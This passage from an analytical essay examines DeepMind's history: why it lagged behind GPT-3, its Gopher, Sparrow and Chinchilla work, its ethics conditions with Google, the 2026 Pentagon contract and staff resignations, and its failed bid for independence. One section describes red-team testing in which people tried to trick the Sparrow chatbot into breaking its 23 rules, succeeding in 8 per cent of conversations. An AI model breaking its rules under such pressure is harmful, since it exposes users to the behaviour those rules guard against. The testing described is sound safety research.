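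Godwin's last reason is the size of the risk. In 2019 it wasn't at all clear that a program would become generally capable by getting better at predicting the internet's text, and trying it would take money and people away from other projects. This is the weakest of the reasons, because OpenAI had less money and took the risk anyway, while DeepMind could easily afford it. The threat to DeepMind's pride and plans may have been larger, since a big bet on text would have meant doubting a decade of work on agents that learn by trial and error. Godwin points out that OpenAI had something to prove in 2019, when many people thought it lacked a clear focus, while DeepMind was coming off a series of triumphs.

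Godwin doesn't list caution as a reason. He isn't hostile to it, since he calls the financial pressure behind the rushed launch in Bing "a little chilling". As a former employee who was fond of his colleagues, he would also have had every reason to credit them with restraint if he had seen it. But his essay is about why DeepMind didn't start GPT-3, and he doesn't discuss how the laboratory handled the language models it built later.

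### Hassabis and the transformer

Mallaby adds a more personal explanation, claiming that the talks with Google about DeepMind's independence made Hassabis less alert to the transformer paper when it came out in June 2017. The transformer lets every word in a passage draw directly on the others and processes them in parallel, so it can use large numbers of chips efficiently. This made it practical to train language models on a large part of the internet.

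The claim fits the dates but explains little by itself. DeepMind was well into those talks by 2017, and a founder negotiating over control of his company will plausibly read fewer papers. But DeepMind had hundreds of other researchers, and some of them certainly took notice, since AlphaFold 2 relies on the same attention mechanism. Google employed the transformer's inventors and had no such distraction, yet it didn't build GPT-3 either. Hassabis also had later chances to notice, when OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018 and a better one, GPT-2, in 2019.

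Branwen doubts that the transformer was decisive. He thinks an older kind of network would probably have worked too, at greater expense, and that the transformer's main advantage is efficiency. In his view, the other laboratories lacked the conviction to spend a few million dollars on a simple idea. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, making the same point. If they are right, Hassabis might not have ordered a model like GPT-3 even if he had read the transformer paper on the day it came out.

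If Mallaby is right that the talks distracted Hassabis, they would presumably have done so in a world without OpenAI too, since they began in 2015 and did not depend on it. DeepMind would have lost some time, but only until the talks ended or somebody else's results got his attention. DeepMind wanted independence partly to control how Google used its technology, so worry about general AI may have indirectly slowed it down. But nobody chose that delay or used it to make anything safer.

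### What the calendar measures

DeepMind's answer to GPT-3 was Gopher, a transformer with 280 billion parameters, described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). The team collected 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news and computer code, trained six models of increasing size, and tested them on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best existing language models on about 81 per cent of the tasks where a comparison was possible. It gained most in reading comprehension and fact-checking and least in logic and mathematics. Perhaps DeepMind ran so many tests to get around Godwin's missing target, since a general text predictor had no single score to beat.

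DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, a little over five weeks, in November and December 2020, according to the appendix where Rae and colleagues calculate the model's carbon emissions. The public first heard of Gopher about a year later, when DeepMind announced it on 8 December 2021.

With that date, the delays between 2020 and 2022 come apart:

| From | To | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
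| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher trained, December 2020 | about 7 months | Slower capability at DeepMind |
| Gopher trained, December 2020 | Gopher paper, December 2021 | about 12 months | Slower disclosure |
| Gopher trained, December 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | about 23 months | Slower release |
| Sparrow paper, September 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | about 2 months | Slower release of a chatbot |

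Only the first row is about capability, and its seven-month gap is short. The gap understates DeepMind's lag a little, because it runs from when OpenAI published to when DeepMind finished training, and OpenAI must have trained GPT-3 some time before May 2020. DeepMind had also passed up the chance to do something similar in 2018 and 2019. But once it saw GPT-3's results, it built a larger model in little more than half a year. Its researchers spent several months of 2020 collecting the text, so they must have decided to go ahead soon after the GPT-3 paper, if not before it.

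About three months after GPT-3 came out, Branwen asked whether DeepMind or Google Brain might be developing something similar, and answered that he thought both lacked the vision. DeepMind was probably already working on Gopher, or about to start. Branwen seems to have been right about why DeepMind was late, but to have overestimated how long it would stay behind. DeepMind behaved like a laboratory that had made a bad bet and changed course when it saw the result.

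The other rows are about what DeepMind kept private. For nearly two years, DeepMind had a model larger than GPT-3 that no outsider could use. If DeepMind had led the field, the public might well have met language models later, but DeepMind's own researchers would have had them all along. Keeping quiet about the model for a year also did little to slow anyone else. By the time the Gopher paper appeared, it could cite Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and a 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced.

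Rae and colleagues don't explain the year-long wait. Caution may have been part of the reason, but DeepMind may also have needed the time to run 152 tests and write a paper of well over a hundred pages, or may have wanted something better ready before showing its first attempt.

### "Not the focus right now"

In December 2021 DeepMind told Fortune that it had no plans to commercialise Gopher. "That's not the focus right now," said Koray Kavukcuoglu, its vice president of research. Fortune noted that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu or Google, and was now signalling that it meant to do more.

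Kavukcuoglu's statement is weak evidence that DeepMind was cautious. He was talking about priorities, and "right now" didn't rule out a product later. The statement fits the science-first strategy just as well, since a laboratory whose owner covers its costs doesn't need to sell its experiments.

The model card, a standard summary that researchers publish with a model, is better evidence. In it, Rae and colleagues name DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users and add, "We will not make this model available publicly." They warn against building applications on Gopher without further work on safety and fairness. Gopher produced toxic text, especially in response to toxic prompts, and larger models in the family did this more than smaller ones. Gopher also associated carpenters with men and receptionists with women. DeepMind's ethics team published a separate paper on the same day that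 sorted 21 concerns about language models into six groups. Fortune's reporter took this partly as an attempt to head off criticism, which may be right.

This caution was real and affected what DeepMind did, but most of it concerned the harms of an unfinished product, such as insults, stereotypes and false information. Engineers can reduce these harms, which removes the reason for waiting. Hassabis's idea of pausing near general AI rests on a different fear, that people might lose control of the system. None of the reasons in the model card would lead a laboratory to stop building larger models. Rae and colleagues suggested that language models could speed up research into safer AI, which is a reason to build more of them.

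### A chatbot with rules

DeepMind showed its care in most detail with Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, presented it in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. They started from Chinchilla, DeepMind's best language model at the time, and trained it as follows:

1. They gave Chinchilla a written example of a polite and helpful conversation to continue, which was enough to make it act as a basic chatbot.
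2. They wrote 23 rules. Sparrow must not make threats, use stereotypes, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings, among other things.
3. They paid people to do two jobs. In one, a person compared several possible replies and picked the best. In the other, a person received a single rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had.
4. They trained other networks to predict these judgements, so that a computer could estimate how much people would like a reply and whether it broke a rule.
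5. They used reinforcement learning to push Sparrow towards replies that people would like and that kept to the rules. Then they collected new judgements on the improved version and went round again.

Sparrow could also search Google and show its answer alongside the passage it had found, so that the people judging the answer could check it. DeepMind had spent a decade using reinforcement learning to win games, and was now using it to make a chatbot behave better.

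People preferred Sparrow's replies to those of the basic chatbot. When Sparrow backed an answer with evidence, the answer was plausible and the evidence supported it 78 per cent of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Glaese and colleagues also found that, across many replies, Sparrow favoured some groups of people over others. The rules didn't catch this because each reply might be acceptable by itself, and the researchers' training of Sparrow could make the bias worse.

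There was a decent argument for keeping Sparrow in the laboratory. More than one in five of its sourced answers failed the test, and one in twelve deliberate attacks got through. With millions of users, some of them trying to break its rules, even a much lower rate would mean a great many failures. Glaese and colleagues gave perhaps DeepMind's clearest written reason for slower release in those years when they wrote that their rules were not comprehensive and would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage."

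It isn't a reason for slower capability, though, because steps 3 to 5 made Sparrow safer and also made people like its answers more, which brought it closer to being a product. Glaese and colleagues mention "real-world usage" as something to prepare for. DeepMind's rivals were also doing this kind of safety work. Glaese and colleagues compare Sparrow with similar chatbots from Google, Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they borrowed Anthropic's division of good behaviour into being helpful, honest and harmless. Sparrow went further than some of these chatbots in testing one rule at a time and in showing its evidence. But OpenAI did not take its safety work as a reason not to release its own chatbot.

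Sparrow also gives some support to Hassabis's later claim that DeepMind already had a rough equivalent of ChatGPT. It could hold a conversation, track what the user meant by "they" and look things up. It's unclear whether it was as good as ChatGPT, because outsiders couldn't try it.

### What Chinchilla told every rival

In March 2022, DeepMind published a paper on how to train language models more efficiently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that nearly everyone, including DeepMind, had been wasting computing power, and explained how to avoid it. If DeepMind had wanted the whole field to go slowly, it would have kept these findings private.

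A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more text to train it on. The cost of training is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of calculations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the words and parts of words that the model reads. If *N* doubles, *D* has to halve. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million parameters to over 16 billion, and fitted a formula to their errors:

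*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the error in predicting text. *E* is the part no model could remove, because people's writing is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little text. The best choice balances the two penalties. The team estimated this balance in three ways and each time found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

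This contradicted the advice that Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had given in 2020. Their rule was that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text, whereas DeepMind's rule was to increase both by a factor of about 3.2. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes OpenAI's mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of training, before the models had settled, which made large models with short training look better than they were.

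As a test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The last column of the table shows the number of tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
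| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The Gopher team had nearly found the problem themselves. They noticed that their largest model did worse than the trend in the smaller ones predicted, and suggested that it might not have been trained for long enough.

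DeepMind's competitors could use the table to correct their own models. With the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, anyone could calculate that GPT-3's computing power would have been better used on a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. This smaller model would also be much cheaper to run, because a computer has to go through the parameters for every word it produces. *EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey of ways to save computing power, lists cheaper fine-tuning and faster answers among the benefits of models like Chinchilla. These benefits matter most to companies that want to serve millions of customers, which DeepMind wasn't trying to do in 2022.

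As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Companies that expect many users now often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. They still start from the question Hoffmann and colleagues asked, and from their finding that the large models of the time had been trained on too little text.

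In Chinchilla and other papers, DeepMind published a good deal of what another laboratory would need to build a better model than Gopher. On the day it announced Gopher, it also published Retro, a method that lets a model look up passages in a huge database. Fortune reported DeepMind's claim that this allowed a model with 7 billion parameters to match GPT-3. DeepMind kept Gopher itself private, but in an appendix to the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues advise "future groups" on how to store a model's numbers during training without losing performance.

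Publishing was normal behaviour for scientists, and Godwin's description of a culture built on papers explains it well. It is hard to reconcile with deliberate caution about capability, because leaders who wanted the field to take an extra decade would at least have hesitated before telling it how to get more out of every chip. Publishing would be more reasonable if the laboratory believed that its competitors would soon discover the same things anyway, or that openness helps outsiders check its work.

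By 2025 DeepMind had tightened its rules on what its researchers could publish. It was then competing directly with OpenAI for customers, which suggests that it became more secretive to protect its position, and that its worries about general AI had not been enough reason to do so in 2022. Without rivals, DeepMind would have had less reason to change those rules. It would probably have kept publishing papers like Hoffmann's, each of which would have made it easier for others to catch up.

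## What did DeepMind's 2014 ethics conditions achieve?

DeepMind's leaders could decide which papers to publish, but not what Google would do with their technology once it owned the company, so they tried to agree on that before they sold. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games, so he didn't need to sell, which gave him leverage.

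The founders came away with two conditions, the ethics board and a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance.

Neither condition limited the speed of DeepMind's research. The board was about who would control general AI, and the promise was about how people could use DeepMind's work. Hodson describes the sale as a way to reach general AI sooner, because it gave DeepMind access to Google's money and computers. Even if Google had fully kept both conditions, they would have been evidence of caution but not of slower progress.

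### A contract that outsiders have never read

Hodson gives the fullest account of the board's powers. He reports that in the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up. Under the agreement, if DeepMind ever created general AI, the Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over unilaterally. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was not cosmetic.

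Outsiders can check very little of this. Neither company has published the agreement or named the board's members. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but his account of the agreement's legal force comes from only one of them.

The agreement's value depends on details that remain secret, such as who decides when a system counts as general AI. If Google's executives decide, they can delay the decision indefinitely and keep the board from ever gaining control. It is also unclear whether the agreement survived the merger of Google's AI laboratories and, if it did, whether it covers Gemini, which the merged laboratory built.

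Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board. If so, the board protected DeepMind from Google but was a much weaker check on DeepMind itself, because the founders would have been reviewing their own work. The board also depended on the founders staying. Suleyman later left and went on to run a large part of Microsoft's AI business. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

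The founders don't seem to have thought the agreement was enough. By 2015 they were asking Google for much greater independence through Project Mario, which would be odd if they already had firm legal control of the technology they cared about most.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale and had publicly warned about the dangers of AI, so he was a natural choice as an overseer. Hassabis, Suleyman, Google co-founder Larry Page, Google chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended.

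*Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, New York Times, 2023) describes a presentation by Suleyman called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He expected AI to destroy a great many jobs, and thought the public would turn on Google unless it shared its wealth. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page argued that AI would create more jobs than it took away.

The board disagreed so much about the danger that it had little chance of agreeing on safeguards. Page and Schmidt also had no need to be persuaded, because Google already owned the technology. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes this as the group's only meeting and quotes Musk's chief of staff as saying that Musk came away thinking it was a sham. The chief of staff had an interest in saying so, since it makes Musk's next move look like a response to Google's indifference.

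Musk helped found OpenAI, and Hoffman was among its donors. Musk could hardly review DeepMind's confidential plans while funding its competitor, so his role as an overseer ended. DeepMind had to look for a replacement board, and the search became part of its talks with Google about independence.

Isaacson's account is hard to reconcile with Hodson's, because in 2019 Hodson's sources still described the Ethics Board as having real legal power. Perhaps the people who met at SpaceX were mostly advisers, and a smaller group that included the founders held the powers in the contract, but nobody has confirmed this.

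DeepMind lost Musk as an overseer because of OpenAI, but the disagreement at SpaceX came about four months before OpenAI existed. If he had not helped to found it, he might have stayed on and the board might have met again, but Page and Schmidt would still have been sceptical and in charge.

### Outside panels for health and for Google

DeepMind tried a more open kind of oversight in its health work. In February 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, whose main product, Streams, was meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Streams needed confidential medical records, so he also created an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. The caution was justified, as the British information commissioner later found that one of DeepMind's partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data.

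The panel's members disagreed about whether it had any power. Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service, left in December 2017. According to Hodson's sources, he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give its members the powers of non-executive directors, who can hold a company's managers to account, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel, told Hodson that it had delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken expected, because its members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality.

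In its June 2018 annual report, the panel pressed DeepMind Health to explain its business model and its relationship with Google, and warned that the company could gain too much market power. Five months later Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind Health into its new health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that the move did not let Google use the data for its other products. So Google may not have broken the promise in the narrow sense. But DeepMind also closed the panel, saying a structure for a British company wouldn't suit a global one. The panel's members would have checked what happened to the data, and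 they lost that role just as Google, the owner they had worried about, took over.

Google's own attempt was even shorter. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met.

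A company's owners might understandably lose patience with outside panels. Outsiders don't have to meet a budget or ship a product, and they can embarrass a company that invited them in good faith, while a rival that never set up a panel escapes the criticism. Choosing the members also causes disputes, because any group broad enough to represent the public will include people some employees can't accept.

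But the health panel is also the best argument for outside oversight. Because DeepMind let the panel's members speak publicly, they could openly identify DeepMind Health's relationship with Google as a problem before Google absorbed the division. However, DeepMind could ignore the panel's advice and then close it. If Hodson's source is right, the secret Ethics Board had legal power over general AI, but outsiders had no way of knowing whether its members ever used it. The founders never created a body that had legal power and could also speak publicly.

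### The promise on weapons

Google's commitment not to build weapons became public in 2018 because its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and Google abandoned it. In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, promising not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms.

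These principles were broader than the founders' condition, since they covered all of Google, but they were also easier to drop. DeepMind had obtained its promise as part of a sale, while the principles were Google's own policy, which it could change without anyone else's agreement.

In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance, the public successor to the promise Hassabis had helped to obtain in 2014. He co-wrote the blog post explaining and defending the new principles, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Neither he nor Google explained what had happened to the 2014 condition. It may have lapsed, or Google's lawyers may have decided that it covered only the work of DeepMind, which had since merged with Google Brain.

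Google then moved into military work in stages. In May 2025 Google Cloud announced that customers could use Gemini on some of the Pentagon's classified systems (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). In December the Pentagon opened a platform that offered Gemini to all defence personnel, and in March 2026 Google supplied the Pentagon's workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified work.

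The agreement that caused the uproar came on 27 April 2026. Google presented it as an amendment to an existing contract. It allowed the Pentagon to use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful governmental purpose", terms that OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, had already accepted. The wording quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* has two parts that pull against each other:

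- Without "appropriate human oversight and control", the Pentagon "should not" use the models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home.
- Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that "should not" creates no obligation that Google could enforce, so the Pentagon could use the models against Google's wishes without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, said that "appropriate human oversight" needn't mean that a person is involved between target selection and firing. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. OpenAI says its own agreement left it in full control of its safety systems. Anthropic had insisted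 on contractual guarantees in February and lost its chance of a deal.

IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that reporting has not established that the Pentagon has used a Google model to choose a target. Google might not know if this had happened, because it can see little of what its customer does on a classified network. In 2014, DeepMind's founders had wanted a promise about exactly that kind of use.

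### What the staff tried

On the day Google signed the deal, more than 600 of its employees, including many from DeepMind and over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They argued that Google should refuse all classified work because its own representatives couldn't find out how the military was using the models. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon's demands. Employees learned of the deal from the news.

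The same kind of protest had worked in 2018, but that protest was much larger and concerned a single contract in a field where Google had few rivals. By 2026, two competitors had signed on similar terms, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing by designating it a supply chain risk. Google responded to the new protest by saying it was "proud" to support national security, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*.

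Some researchers left, including Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years and resigned in June. In the same month, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had resigned over the same contracts. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had fought the deal from the inside and that Hassabis insisted afterwards that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 deletion, although the current principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law. Turner also objects to "building a world-reshaping technology on personal trust", which is what staff have to rely on when they can't see or enforce the safeguards.

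Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, and he has said that current models are not robust enough for it. Later that month Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been working on electrical grids, left after three years. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she also objected to Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google says that it reviews its public-sector contracts against its policies and principles, and that staff have channels for raising concerns.

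These three resignations don't show what most of the laboratory's thousands of employees thought. The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, but gave no total. Some employees may have stayed quiet because of their contracts. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, some British staff had signed a clause that barred them for life from criticising the company. In late October an executive told them that Google wouldn't enforce it against people who left. In November Google said it had dropped the lifelong part for new employees, but existing contracts did not change.

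Other staff tried to gain a formal say. DeepMind's British employees voted in April to unionise, and on 5 May they asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, they wanted Google to promise not to build technology mainly meant to hurt people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The first two demands are close to what the founders had asked for before the sale, and twelve years later DeepMind's employees evidently didn't think they had either.

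Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to trigger a formal ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that a vote was coming soon. She says the unions would represent 1,200 employees, while WIRED's figure was about 1,000.

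Winning the ballot might not get employees what they want. DeepMind argues that the unions could bargain over issues like holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company takes. British law partly supports this argument. A union that wins recognition through the committee gains the right to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays, unless the employer agrees to more. Employees could still use a union to organise, and Steinhorn reports that management worries about losing researchers who would be hard to replace. But a new ethics board or a veto over military work would again need Google's consent.

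### Would Google have kept its word without a race?

The founders asked for their conditions before OpenAI existed, when asking might have lost them the sale. This makes the conditions better evidence that they cared about the dangers of AI than anything Hassabis has said since ChatGPT came out. The conditions are much weaker evidence of what a field led by DeepMind would have done, because the founders no longer made the decisions after the sale. The conditions didn't stop Google from taking over DeepMind's health division or pursuing the Pentagon's business.

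Someone who thinks a field led by DeepMind would have moved more slowly could answer that competition led Google to break its promises. Google's public pledge on weapons gives this some support. Google kept the pledge for more than six years, dropped it while competing hard with OpenAI, and gave competition as a reason. If no rival had been willing to sign a contract with the Pentagon, Google would have found it easier to refuse one.

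The argument is weaker for the rest of the record. Page and Schmidt dismissed the worries at SpaceX before OpenAI existed. Google took over DeepMind Health in 2018 and dissolved its external council in 2019, when language models were still mostly a research topic. It signed the Nimbus contract the year before ChatGPT came out. The competition it cited in 2025 was also partly between countries, and China would have had its own AI programme even if OpenAI had never been founded.

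The lack of rivals would also have weakened DeepMind's position inside Google. Hodson thought that Hassabis's influence came partly from his researchers' loyalty, because Google would rather have them at DeepMind than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Without another leading laboratory to hire them, researchers who objected to Google's conduct could have threatened to leave less credibly, so Google would have had less to fear from ignoring the people who had asked for the promises.

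## Why did DeepMind's bids for independence from Google fail?

By 2015 DeepMind's founders had sold their company to Google but still hoped to limit what Google could do with it. The sale had given them two safeguards, a secret agreement and an ethics board that met once, at SpaceX. In Project Mario they asked Google for a stronger one, a legal structure that would prevent any one company from controlling general AI. Google ended the talks after about six years.

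Mallaby gives the fullest account, in a chapter of *The Infinity Machine* that the magazine Colossus published on 31 March 2026. Most of the known figures come from that chapter and so depend on one writer's sources. The Wall Street Journal had reported the talks and their outcome in May 2021, which gives the outline some independent support.

### A board of nine

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which owned Google alongside separate companies working on areas like ageing research and smart thermostats. Larry Page ran Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai took over Google. The separate companies were an obvious precedent for a business that belonged to the group without belonging to Google.

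DeepMind's founders wanted more than a separate division. They planned a board of nine people: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. If the board decided by simple majority, a proposal would need five votes. In a serious dispute between the companies, such as whether to supply a general AI system to an army, each side would therefore need the votes of at least two independent members. Much would then depend on who appointed those members, since Alphabet might in practice have six votes if it could choose and dismiss them.

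In 2016 the founders got as far as a term sheet with Page, an outline of a deal that comes before the full contracts and normally doesn't oblige either side to complete it. Page was running Alphabet as a group of separate companies with strong leaders, and he may have seen a semi-independent DeepMind as another of them. He probably wasn't acting on the founders' fears about AI, since he had dismissed such worries at SpaceX.

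Pichai objected that November. He had more to lose than Page did, because he ran Google's search engine, phones and cloud business, all of which could use DeepMind's research. He had called AI the key to the company's future, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), a summary of the Journal's report. Under the founders' plan, people outside Google could have refused him the most important version of that technology.

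### The walk-away plan

The founders also planned to raise $5 billion so that DeepMind could operate without Google if Google refused. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who had been at the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1 billion of it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, says that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Hoffman themselves, and that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to push Google to let DeepMind go.

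A plan like this can help in a negotiation even if nobody carries it out, because the other side has to consider what happens if the talks fail. Google had bought DeepMind largely for its researchers, who could resign. With $5 billion in backing, the founders could have offered many of them jobs immediately.

The threat had obvious weaknesses, though. Hoffman's pledge covered a fifth of the money. The founders would have had to raise the rest from others willing to back a laboratory with hardly any revenue, and Google could have refused to sell at any price. If the founders had walked out, they would have lost DeepMind's code, its patents and its easy access to Google's chips.

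Hoffman was also one of OpenAI's first donors, so his pledge makes a single leader seem less natural. Even a friend of DeepMind was willing to fund two laboratories that both said they wanted to build general AI for everyone's benefit.

### From a new kind of company to a video call

In June 2017 the founders told DeepMind's staff that it would become a "global interest company", a term they had coined and which had no settled legal meaning. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the Journal, reports that they had considered several structures, including one that nonprofit groups use. British charities, for instance, are often companies limited by guarantee. These have no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, so nobody can gain control by buying shares.

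The announcement was risky because no one had signed a final agreement. It made backing out more awkward for Google, since researchers who had joined for the mission would be disappointed, but also for Hassabis, who had now promised his staff something that only Google could deliver.

For a while Google seemed open to a deal. The terms under discussion in 2018 would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, much more than the founders had hoped to raise for the walk-away plan. But that deal collapsed too. In December 2019 Page stepped down and Pichai, who had objected in 2016, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. Suleyman left DeepMind for a job at Google the same month.

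Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the bid for independence was over. He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how people used it. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) identifies the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Google said Suleyman sat on it, according to Fudzilla, but by then he worked for Google.

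The founders' plan would have given Alphabet three of nine seats, but Google's executives held most of the seats on the new council. DeepMind told The Verge that it still had "operational autonomy". It probably did choose its own research projects and hire its own people, but the founders had been asking for a say over what happened to general AI after someone had built it.

### Why Google could refuse

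The founders' legal position was weak because they had sold the company. Google owned the shares and, with them, nearly everything DeepMind's employees invented. A term sheet and an announcement to their own staff gave the founders little they could enforce.

The founders did have the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement from the sale. 9to5Google, summarising Hodson's reporting in 2019, presumed that it still applied after the creation of Alphabet. If the agreement was as solid as Hodson's source said, it may help explain why Google negotiated for years rather than refusing at once. But it would give the board control only once DeepMind had created general AI, so it was of little use to the founders in 2018.

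The Verge reports that Google told DeepMind independence made no sense after Google had invested so much money. That objection was reasonable, since DeepMind had relied heavily on Google to cover its losses. Alphabet's directors also answer to shareholders, who might have asked why Alphabet was paying $15 billion for less control over a company it already owned. From Google's side, the founders had sold the company in 2014 and were now asking for part of it back, along with a large grant.

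The founders' motives were also mixed. They argued that no single corporation should control such a powerful technology, and the three independent seats suggest that they meant it, since a purely selfish plan would have given those seats to DeepMind. But independence, under a board that Alphabet couldn't dominate, would also have given them much more power than they had as managers of a subsidiary. Mallaby told Axios that critics of Hassabis see him as "messianic", so consumed with being the person who brings AI to the world that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

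Delay favoured Google, because DeepMind's researchers kept working during the negotiations and Google owned the results. By April 2021 DeepMind had made its breakthrough on proteins and trained Gopher, so Google had more reason to keep it than in 2015. The founders' strongest threat was to leave and take their best people with them. They could have done this at any point in those six years, but none of them left to set up the independent laboratory, and each year that they stayed must have made the threat less believable.

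### A sprint, a hospital business and a trading desk

The founders wanted to control how general AI was used. The nine-member board and the nonprofit structure both served that aim, and both are evidence of caution. It's harder to find anything in Project Mario that would have slowed the work down.

Mallaby reports that the founders urged Alphabet's board to fund a sprint for general AI. People who think the technology is dangerous can still want this. They may reason that if somebody is going to build general AI, it should be a careful group, and that a careful group can only be sure of building it first by moving fast. This position is coherent and resembles Hassabis's idea of elite scientists in a bunker, but it leaves the care until the end of a fast project. The founders were also asking Alphabet to pay for more when it already paid for nearly everything they did.

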